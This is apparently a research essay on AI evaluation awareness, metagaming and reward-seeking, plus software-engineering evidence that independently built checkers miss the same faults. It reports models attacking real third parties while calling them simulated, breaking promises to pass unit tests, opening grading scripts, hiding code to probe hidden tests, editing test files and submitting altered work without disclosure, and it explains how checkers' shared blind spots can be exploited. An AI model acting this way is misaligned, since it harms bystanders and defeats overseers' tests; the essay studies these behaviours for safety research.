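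Developers now report on models' awareness of being tested in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, and according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of its card, it made about 30% more remarks about testing than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. Readings of the model's activations suggested that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts, whether or not it said so. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes stated awareness as "significantly higher than in prior models". In the card for the more capable Mythos 5, Anthropic also covers reasoning about grading and calls the rates "significant, and not always verbalized".

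OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, also reports awareness of being tested that the model states in its reasoning. Rates from different companies are hard to compare because each uses its own scenarios. The common test by Li and colleagues allows a better comparison. GPT-5.4 scored 0.83 on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87, close to the 0.89 for Opus 4.6. High rates already affect what outside testers can conclude. Heidari and colleagues describe one evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being evaluated.

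### The replay of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI tested how well Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it tried to compromise a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

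The model may have attacked because it believed everything it met was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this by recreating the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often acknowledged that an attack would do harm, yet it frequently attacked in those same situations.

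The model may have disbelieved the claim that the target was real, since a test designer could have written it. But its answers to direct questions suggest that it called the situation a simulation at least partly to justify an action it was going to take anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as evidence of misalignment even when the model dismisses the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

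Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Either better training or better recognition of the test could explain the improvement, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about which one does, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More replays of the same kind would not easily settle this, because a model that recognizes one simulation may well recognize the next.

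### False alarms and sensitivity to style

Models also mistake real use for tests. In one experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, and the models answered "test" about half the time. The rate depended partly on which model had written the replies in the session. It was 41% for Claude Opus 4.5, 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. A model can make this mistake often and still have a high AUROC, because a high AUROC requires only that tests score higher than real use, even if both score high.

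How often a model identifies a test also depends on the wording of the question. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the request, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. Relying on a single question could therefore make the model seem to recognize almost none of these tests or most of them.

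A simpler cause of false positives is that probes can respond to a prompt's format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of real use. The probe labeled 94.5% of ordinary user requests as tests after a language model rewrote them as benchmark questions, but it labeled none of a set of conversational test items as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone made almost no difference, so the probe was responding to layout rather than to style in general.

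Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. False alarms fell to 7.2%, and the probe identified every conversational test item. This shows that the model's activations contain information about more than layout, but not necessarily a belief about being tested. Devbunova evaluated the new probe on items from the same four collections used to train it, so it could have learned to tell the collections apart.

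### Knowing that a check is coming

The AI system in the reactor example is certain that a check is coming, but to decide which fault to choose, it also has to know what simulators usually leave out. None of the measurements of evaluation awareness tests for that kind of knowledge. A model could score a perfect 1 on EvalDetectBench without knowing anything about which faults a checker misses.

An AI model that recognizes when it is being tested can pass a check without finding a fault that the checker misses. If it avoids every fault while the check is running, even a perfect checker will accept it. But it has to recognize every test. If it recognized each of ten tests 90% of the time, independently, it would recognize all ten only about 35% of the time. Unless a reactor controller's software can distinguish the simulator from the real tank, its designer has to guess the checker's gaps in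 advance.

Some cues help a model guess how it will be checked more than others. A model can tell from multiple-choice formatting that someone will probably grade its answer, but not much about how. If it remembers a benchmark, it can sometimes remember the scoring rule too. A model that works out the purpose of a test, as Sonnet 3.7 sometimes did, can rule out checkers that look for something else, but it still has to guess the remaining checkers' pass marks and what they overlook. Knowledge of how people design tests may also affect results even when a model doesn't explicitly recognize that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deckenbach and others in which models that had acquired such knowledge in training scored as safer, even when their reasoning never mentioned a test.

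## How models infer what an unseen grader will reject

A *grader* is a checker that scores a model's output, such as a program that runs tests on code or a second language model that reads a report. A model that can detect that it is being tested still has to infer what the grader will reject. It can do this partly from general knowledge, because people tend to grade similar tasks in similar ways.

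The model can start from how people usually grade similar tasks. It then uses clues in the instructions and files to form hypotheses about this particular grader, and chooses the output most likely to pass if those hypotheses are right. In the earlier notation, the usual practice and the clues give the model q(c), its probability for each possible checker.

Suppose a model cannot solve a programming task. It can write code that recognizes the visible tests and returns the expected answers, or it can report that it failed. A grader that runs only the visible tests accepts the fake solution and rejects the report. A grader with extra hidden tests rejects both. A grader that checks for honesty accepts only the report. If the model assigns these graders probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it estimates that the fake has a 60% chance of passing and the report 10%, so it cheats. If a phrase in the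 instructions changes the probabilities to 20%, 20% and 60%, the model reports its failure and looks honest, although in both cases it chose the response most likely to pass.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reproduces a transcript in which an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task but must promise a supervisor never to use it. The model first considers that this may be a test of honesty and that it should therefore report that it cannot finish. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, and that these would fail if it gave an honest report. It decides that this cannot be the honesty test, recalls that its graders usually check whether the tests pass, makes the promise and breaks it.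 The researchers had already trained this model on invented documents about grading and chose the transcript as a clear example, so it is weak evidence of how often models reason this way.

### Metagaming in the training of o3

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks such reasoning through part of o3's reinforcement learning, in which a grader scored the model's attempts at tasks and the model's weights were changed to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This part of the training came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities.

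*Metagaming* means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's story. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. It is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might notice a violation is metagaming, whether or not it has a view on being tested. The reasoning still counts as metagaming if the model is wrong about how it will be graded.

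Some of the reasoning in the published excerpts is specific about how the checker might work. In a test built around an impossible coding task, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch how it had gotten around the requirements. In another test, the model had to decide whether to falsify a plant's records. It guessed that a language model might score how believable its report was, or that the scoring might look for certain keywords. A searcher would need to form hypotheses like these about how someone built the checker to find the checker's gaps.

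On tests of alignment, the share of samples in which the model wrote that someone was evaluating its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training, although the training included no alignment tasks. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning found that metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the record-falsification test metagaming kept rising while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

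In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In another version, scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where it had something to gain from working out how people would use its score.

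When asked, the authors said that everyday jobs such as fixing bugs in a codebase also produce this reasoning. The model often thought just as much about what the grader would accept, what hidden tests would check and how the grader was probably built. Very simple programming exercises and single chat questions produced almost none of this reasoning. The authors' informal explanation is that the model reasons about graders in situations where doing so would have helped it score well in training.

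Models also look for the grader directly. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 from this run searched for or opened grading scripts in up to a third of samples on some tests. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests advanced models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. A developer can stop both by keeping the checker off the machine and running it once, after the work is finished, but a model can still use general knowledge to guess what the checker will reject.

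### Between capabilities training and release

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at the end of the capabilities run with the released version, which had been through safety training. The results varied widely between tests. On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. In the record-falsification test, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

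The authors could not yet tell which of two explanations accounts for the large fall. The model may have learned to report honestly because its developers want honesty, or it may have learned what this sort of test rewards and stopped writing about it. The second explanation is harder to dismiss given the result on the coding task, where a model that had gone through safety training still reasoned about graders in more than half of its attempts.

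Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, but reviewers have confirmed far fewer cases there. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal OpenAI traffic on Codex, the company's coding assistant, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of public ChatGPT traffic. One rate is per conversation and the other is per turn, and they come from different models, so comparing them doesn't show which product has more metagaming. Both rates exclude reasoning about graders that the models did not write down and cases that the initial flagging missed.

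### Two copies with opposite beliefs

What a model writes about graders or about being tested is an unreliable guide to what it does. On tests designed to provoke attempts to please a grader, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues therefore set out to measure *reward-seeking*, acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether or not the developer or user wants that. If a model is reward-seeking, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behavior.

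Telling the model what the grader wants does not work well. The model may not believe it, or may treat the statement as a test and give the answer it thinks the real evaluator wants. In one transcript, a model sided with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward that choice. So the researchers taught the beliefs through training documents. For each invented fact, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, set in a world where the fact was true. The model being studied then trained on them as it would on ordinary web pages. The documents described what people or graders prefer but never how AI models respond, so the model could not copy the behavior from them.

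Most of the preferences were matters of taste in programming, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text, and whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. A model has no independent reason to think that graders would favor one option over the other.

Changing only a model's belief about its grader would not show whether the model is trying to please the grader or the users. A model that learns its grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them to please the users. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned similarly. It read that a fictional European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to use them.

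The final experiment therefore gave the grader an opponent. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature, such as comprehensions, and that another party prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The other party was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional European law, which served as a control that should matter little. The *grader gap* is

R(grader wants the feature, other party opposes it) − R(grader opposes it, other party wants it),

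where R is the share of a copy's valid answers that show the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap means that the model sides with the other party. A fixed habit of using comprehensions would raise both rates equally and leave the gap at zero.

To average over several features, the researchers used the difference in log-odds, ln(R/(1−R)), instead of the difference in rates. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0 or 1, where rates have little room to move. For example, a rise from 1% to 10% counts between six and seven times as much as a rise from 45% to 54%.

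To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party: the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python exercises, the gaps identified the right party for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users on comprehensions. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model already favoring the grader. The method is therefore better at detecting changes in a model than at measuring how strongly it favors one party in absolute terms.

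### Growth over training and the tests of honesty

The researchers applied the method to four successive versions of o3 from the same capabilities run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, and tested each on 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap grew on average over training whenever the grader was one of the two parties, but it changed comparatively little when both parties came from the group of users, leadership and European law. If later versions had simply become better at following any preference they read about, the gaps between those parties should have grown too. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, and all the evidence for growth comes from this single run.

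Because quotation marks are harmless, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty instead. Documents for one copy of the model said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Documents for the other copy said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership demands finishing the task at any cost. Both copies then got the task in which finishing the code means breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

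| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise in close to 87% of cases before training on any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks changed this rate little, while learning that it rewards honesty almost ended the behavior, as one would expect if the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. The early version's results are harder to interpret, because its rate fell well below the starting level whichever documents it read. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents made the model think more about honesty and promises. In the record-falsification test, the gap between the two sets was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

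An experiment on models that had learned to cheat gave a similar result. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks that accepted any solution passing the unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly these models and the original versions followed the grader's supposed preference for comprehensions or loops. Averaged over the three opponents, the gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

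### Knowledge that arrives without a query

Neither copy in these experiments saw a verdict from the grader described in its documents. The documents alone determined which way the behavior changed, so written information about a grader can change what a model submits even if the model never queries the grader.

The model's readiness to use such knowledge did come from feedback, but from different graders that scored it repeatedly during earlier training. Even if the company in the reactor example kept its simulator completely secret, the searcher could already have learned from that training to work out what checkers reward.

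*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 study by Marks, Treutlein and others at Anthropic and elsewhere, used documents in a similar way to teach a model what reward models prefer. A reward model is a trained network that acts as a grader, and it can have biases that its developers never intended. According to Højmark and colleagues, models trained in this way generalized to behave in line with the preferences described in the documents. This resembles the case of a hidden checker more closely than a preference for quotation marks does, because a reward model's biases are the kind of gap that a searcher could use.

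How much such beliefs affect a model's behavior is less clear. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often recall an invented fact when asked directly but did not use it in a task. Recall was still low on some tasks even though they had left out two features of the standard training recipe to make the facts easier to recall. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a more serious limit. It trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting a flawed reward as compatible with good behavior, because it helps developers find and repair the flaw. The documents were meant to stop a model that learns such exploits from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they did not. Reading about graders can evidently change which of two outputs a model chooses without changing how it generalizes from its later training.

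Real knowledge about checkers may be more robust than these invented facts. The experiments had to overcome a model's existing beliefs with a few thousand documents, some about implausible rules. A model that has read thousands of real accounts of how engineers validate simulators has no such conflict to resolve. But that knowledge is scattered across many sources, and it is seldom stated plainly that graders reward one thing over another, so the model would have to piece more of it together.

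### The dispute over what the reasoning shows

Critics object that metagaming is poorly defined. Someone who sets a task usually wants the model to consider what counts as doing it well, which naturally involves thinking about assessment. The model sees only the text, which may not make clear where the task's scenario ends. In one of the published transcripts, the model is asked whether a text is part of how developers oversee it, and it could hardly answer without thinking about oversight.

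The authors accept that the concept is loose and say they chose this transcript to show how tangled the reasoning can become. They point to clearer cases, such as a model that decides against cheating because a monitor might be watching, though nothing in the task mentions one. The objection matters for the percentages, because a monitor using a different definition would count a different number of samples. It matters less for whether models can guess at hidden checks, because a model can consider hidden tests whether or not its developers would have approved.

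A second objection is that many behaviors that look like attempts to please a grader are habits. If a simple grader rewarded a certain phrase in nearly every training task, the model may keep using the phrase without considering a grader, even after a user explains that it doesn't help. Such a habit would not adapt to a new checker. Critics add that the same models do useful work every day without looking for a scoring rule, which would be strange if they tried to game every request.

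The grader gap is good evidence that habits don't explain everything, because a fixed habit would affect both copies equally. At least one prominent critic accepts this and disputes only how much of everyday behavior it explains. *Why do models task game* adds evidence from a different model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, in a more realistic setting. The model had to speed up the charts on a web dashboard until they appeared in under 150 milliseconds. A local script measured the speed and compared the charts with the originals. According to the project's notes, the automatic tests that decide whether a change goes live were temporarily skipping both checks. The model's instructions were to submit the work if it met the target and otherwise to undo its changes.

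In one run, the model noted more than once that the automatic tests would not detect altered charts, but at first it decided to keep the charts correct. It later undid all its work, started again, and submitted a version that took 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7% of the original output. Its summary did not mention the difference. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs. In 101 runs checked for evaluation awareness, the model never wrote that it was in a test. *Why do models task game* reports that the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success all causally affect whether it cheats. The study does not estimate how much cheating in general comes from these beliefs.

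In the dashboard case, the model found a gap in the checks without submitting a draft to test them. It read which checks would run and worked out that altered charts would pass. But the project's notes stated the gap outright, which made this much easier than inferring from general knowledge that a secret simulator leaves out fouling.

A third explanation is that models talk about graders to excuse something they were going to do anyway. A model already inclined to break a rule can reason that the grader expects it to, much as the model in the July 2026 incident treated real people as simulated. The o3 study suggests that this is part of the explanation. It also describes the reasoning as so long and roundabout that a reader can find support in it for several incompatible motives. But if talk of graders were only an excuse, training the model on different documents should not have reduced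 its promise-breaking from 87% to 9%.

Context may account for much of the remaining disagreement. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real exploits, and reported that the model would do harmful or deceptive things for a high score. The model appeared aligned when nothing suggested a reward or a grade, or when the grader would reward the same action that an aligned model would take. A company that asks for a reactor controller and announces a final acceptance test has suggested that the work will be graded, so how these models behave in casual conversation is a poor guide to what they would do on that task.

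### Recognizing a test and misjudging it

A model can recognize a test and still be wrong about what it rewards. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes versions of o3 that often correctly identified a test of alignment, reasoned about it at length and then chose the misaligned action. In one published example, the model was deciding whether to answer questions badly on purpose. It wrongly argued that the test must be looking for a model cunning enough to do this, and concluded that it should fail the questions. The researchers were not sure that this argument caused its choice.

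The figures for the record-falsification test suggest that such failures were common. At the end of capabilities training, the model metagamed in 54.9% of samples and took the misaligned action in 95.2%. These add up to 150.1%, so at least 50.1% of samples contained both. The model therefore took the misaligned action in at least 91% of the samples where it metagamed, despite reasoning about oversight.

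Not all of these failures were wrong predictions. The model had instructions to keep the plant running at all costs, and it may have followed them while knowing what the testers would think. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the grader-gap study, points out that a model can reason about oversight and then ignore what the grader wants, or even act against it. So whether a model passes or fails a check doesn't prove whether it predicted the check correctly.

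Other evidence suggests that the training increased the model's inclination to mention tests more than its skill at recognizing them. Its spontaneous remarks about alignment tests rose tenfold, but when Schoen and Nitishinskaya asked it afterwards to distinguish real transcripts from tests, it did not become significantly better at this over the same period.

### How accurate the predictions are

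The studies of metagaming and reward-seeking measure how readily models reason about graders and act on beliefs about them, but not whether those beliefs are correct. The grader-gap experiment deliberately uses false beliefs. A brief search found no study that measures how accurately a model predicts the verdicts of a real checker it has not seen.

*Seq@K* (2026) has the closest design. It lets a model attempt the same task several times, with feedback after each failure. The feedback comes from critics, some of which have the grading rubric, the list of points on which the grader scores the answer. A critic without the rubric has to judge what is wrong with an attempt, which partly means guessing about the grader. But the experiment scores the model's later attempts, not the critic's guesses. The model is also told each time it fails, so the results cannot show how well a searcher would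 do without feedback.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models' beliefs about graders are at least partly right. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found activity inside the model that represents its grader and suppressed it. The model's training score fell, as one would expect if the representation had been helping it satisfy the grader. Its behavior also changed, mostly in style and presentation, according to Anthropic. However, the model had learned about the graders in those training environments from the many scores they gave it. Predicting the verdict of a checker that had never scored it would be harder.

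A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could show a model a set of reactor controllers with known faults, ask which ones a secret simulator will accept, and then run the simulator. They would need to repeat this with simulators from many teams and compare the model's ranking of the faults, especially the one it ranks first, with how often the simulators actually miss each fault. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because a model that always predicts acceptance is right 90% of the time if a simulator accepts 90% of the controllers.

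## Why independently built checks miss the same faults

Knowing how people build checkers helps a searcher only if different people tend to overlook the same things. Some of the best evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers have asked many people to separately write the same program and counted how often the programs fail on the same inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

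In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way to make software more reliable. Several programmers write the same program without talking to one another, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million. Airbus used a pair of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner.

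*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that no single set could filter the same fault out of all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

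Six of the programs never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%. Knight and Leveson used these rates to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same case if they failed independently. If program i fails with probability p_i, the probability that none fails is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). They calculated the probability that exactly one fails from the same rates, then subtracted both probabilities from 1 to get the probability that two or more fail. This predicts about 126 such cases in a million. The actual number was 1,255, including two cases where eight programs failed at once. That is 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

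Four of the programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. Neither mistake came from the specification. About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all appeared at both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

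The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how much knowing this population of programs would help someone who wanted one to fail. A randomly chosen program failed on 0.07% of cases. Its chance of failing rose to about 1.8%, or 26 times as high, on a case where another randomly chosen program had failed. Someone who knew which cases were hardest would pick one on which eight of the 27 programs failed. A randomly chosen program would fail on that case about 30% of the time, over 400 times the average rate. The estimate is crude because a program counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, and most of those results were intermediate steps that might not have changed the launch decision. A deliberate search might also have found harder cases than a million random draws did.

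### The reply to the critics

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and several former students. They argued that the programs were poor, the testing was inadequate and the problem was too small to allow much variety. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed far less often than those in the only UCLA experiment that had reported a failure rate suitable for comparison. That rate was 27%, though the UCLA researchers may have picked difficult test cases. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their critics' own experiments had never tested for statistical independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, run by a group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test for it and reached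 the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

Knight and Leveson reply that programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. Two simulators could therefore miss the same fault in a controller for different reasons, and comparing their code might not reveal this. Knight and Leveson also suggest that the people who write test data are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers. They cite a study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. If they are right, a developer's checker can miss the same faults as the candidate's designer, as well as the same faults as other checkers.

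The experiment was limited to short programs, between 327 and 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson confine their conclusion to this one problem. They also don't claim that extra versions are useless. Groups of three programs deciding by majority failed on average in 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for single programs.

### Why independent work does not give independent failures

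After the experiment, the students named the parts of the problem they had found hardest, and their answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show mathematically why this matters. They define θ(x) as the chance that a program fails on input x when it is chosen at random from all the programs that programmers might write for a specification. For a checker, the input is a faulty candidate and failing means accepting it, so θ(x) is the miss rate from earlier.

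Now choose two programs independently. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and neither choice affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that might come up gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

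The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two programs' average failure rates. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together at a higher rate than that product, even if their authors never met. This happens because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

Plausible simulators miss the three reactor faults 10%, 40% and 95% of the time, an average of 48%. Treating misses as independent gives a 23% chance that two simulators both miss a randomly chosen fault. The true figure is the average of the squared miss rates, 36%, and the difference of about 12 points is the variance in miss rates across the faults. If one simulator has already missed the fault, the chance that another also misses it is 74%. The error is much larger with five simulators. Assuming independence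 gives a 2.6% chance that a random fault gets past all five, but the true figure is 26%.

Multiplying two programs' failure rates underestimates how often both fail on the same input, even more so when hard inputs are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program handles 99% of inputs correctly. The other 1% consists of four kinds of input, on which 10% to 70% of programs fail, depending on the kind. An average program then fails on 0.58% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

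Eckhardt and Lee used their formula to calculate how many versions of a program a critical system needs. In one case, the average version fails twice in 10,000 runs, no input makes more than 10% of programmers' versions fail, and the system uses the majority output. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but 17 under the model. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume how difficulty varies across inputs because nobody had measured it, so the figure of 17 is an illustration of the effect, not a forecast.

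They also found that a majority vote can be less reliable than a single version. If more than half of all programmers fail on some input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. Suppose the reactor company accepted any controller that passed at least three of five simulators. The chance of accepting a controller with the hot-feed fault would fall from 10% with a single simulator to 0.9%, and for the slow-valve fault it would fall from 40% to 32%. But for the fouling fault it would rise from 95% to 99.9%. The company would do better to reject any controller that fails even one simulator. This would lower the chance of accepting the fouling fault to 77%, although it would also reject more sound controllers.

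If separately written programs fail together more often than they would by chance, that is evidence that some inputs are much harder than others. The variance in the formula measures this difference in difficulty, and a searcher who knows which inputs are hard can exploit it.

### Using different methods on purpose

So far both programs have come from the same population. A developer could instead require the teams to work differently, for example with different programming languages or different kinds of model. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the theory to this case. If programs written with method A fail on input x with probability θ_A(x), and those written with method B with probability θ_B(x), then

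P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were statistically independent.

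Suppose some teams build reactor simulators from chemical equations, and others fit theirs to several years of plant records. The miss rates used so far are for simulators built from equations. The plant records include long periods with fouled surfaces but very few days of unusually hot feed. The table gives invented miss rates for both methods.

| Fault | Equations | Plant records | Two equation-based simulators | One of each |
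|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot feed | 10% | 80% | 1% | 8% |
| Slow valve | 40% | 45% | 16% | 18% |
| Fouling | 95% | 20% | 90% | 19% |
| Average | 48% | 48% | 36% | 15% |

The two methods are equally good on average. If their misses were independent, a pair of simulators would miss 23% of faults, but two of the same kind miss more than that and one of each kind misses fewer. Mixing the methods makes a much bigger difference against an informed searcher, whose best chance of getting a fault past the pair falls from 90% to 19%. It helps because it removes the single fault that nearly every simulator missed.

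To choose a good pair of methods, a developer would need to know which faults each one misses, and in practice it rarely does. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different method may also be a worse one, and that two simulators built with the better method can then beat a mixed pair. Covariances between real methods are probably positive in most cases. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between methods when they analyzed the Knight–Leveson programs. They found a negative one in another experiment, but researchers had planted errors in it deliberately, and Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Still, if methods are equally good in other respects and any single simulator can reject the design, mixing methods never does worse on average than using only one. With five simulators and three such methods, in theory it is better to split the simulators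 two, two and one among the methods than three, one and one.

Keeping teams separate can also make shared errors harder to catch. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. Those conversations are an important way of catching errors in the requirements, and every team that follows faulty requirements will repeat their errors.

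### Language models that give the same wrong answers

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have started to experiment with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A company can now build checkers the same way, by asking several models to write simulators or to judge a design directly. How much protection this gives depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

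*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
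| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that a model that errs picks among the wrong options at random. This understates how much agreement to expect, because question writers include tempting wrong options, and people who err would also tend to choose those. So the table does not show that models resemble each other more than people do. But the agreement is equally harmful to a developer who relies on several models, whatever its cause.

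More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both erred. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Using a checker from a different company than the designer may therefore help less than expected. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

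*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models in its sample missed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others. The answer key may be wrong in a few of these cases, which would make the models right.

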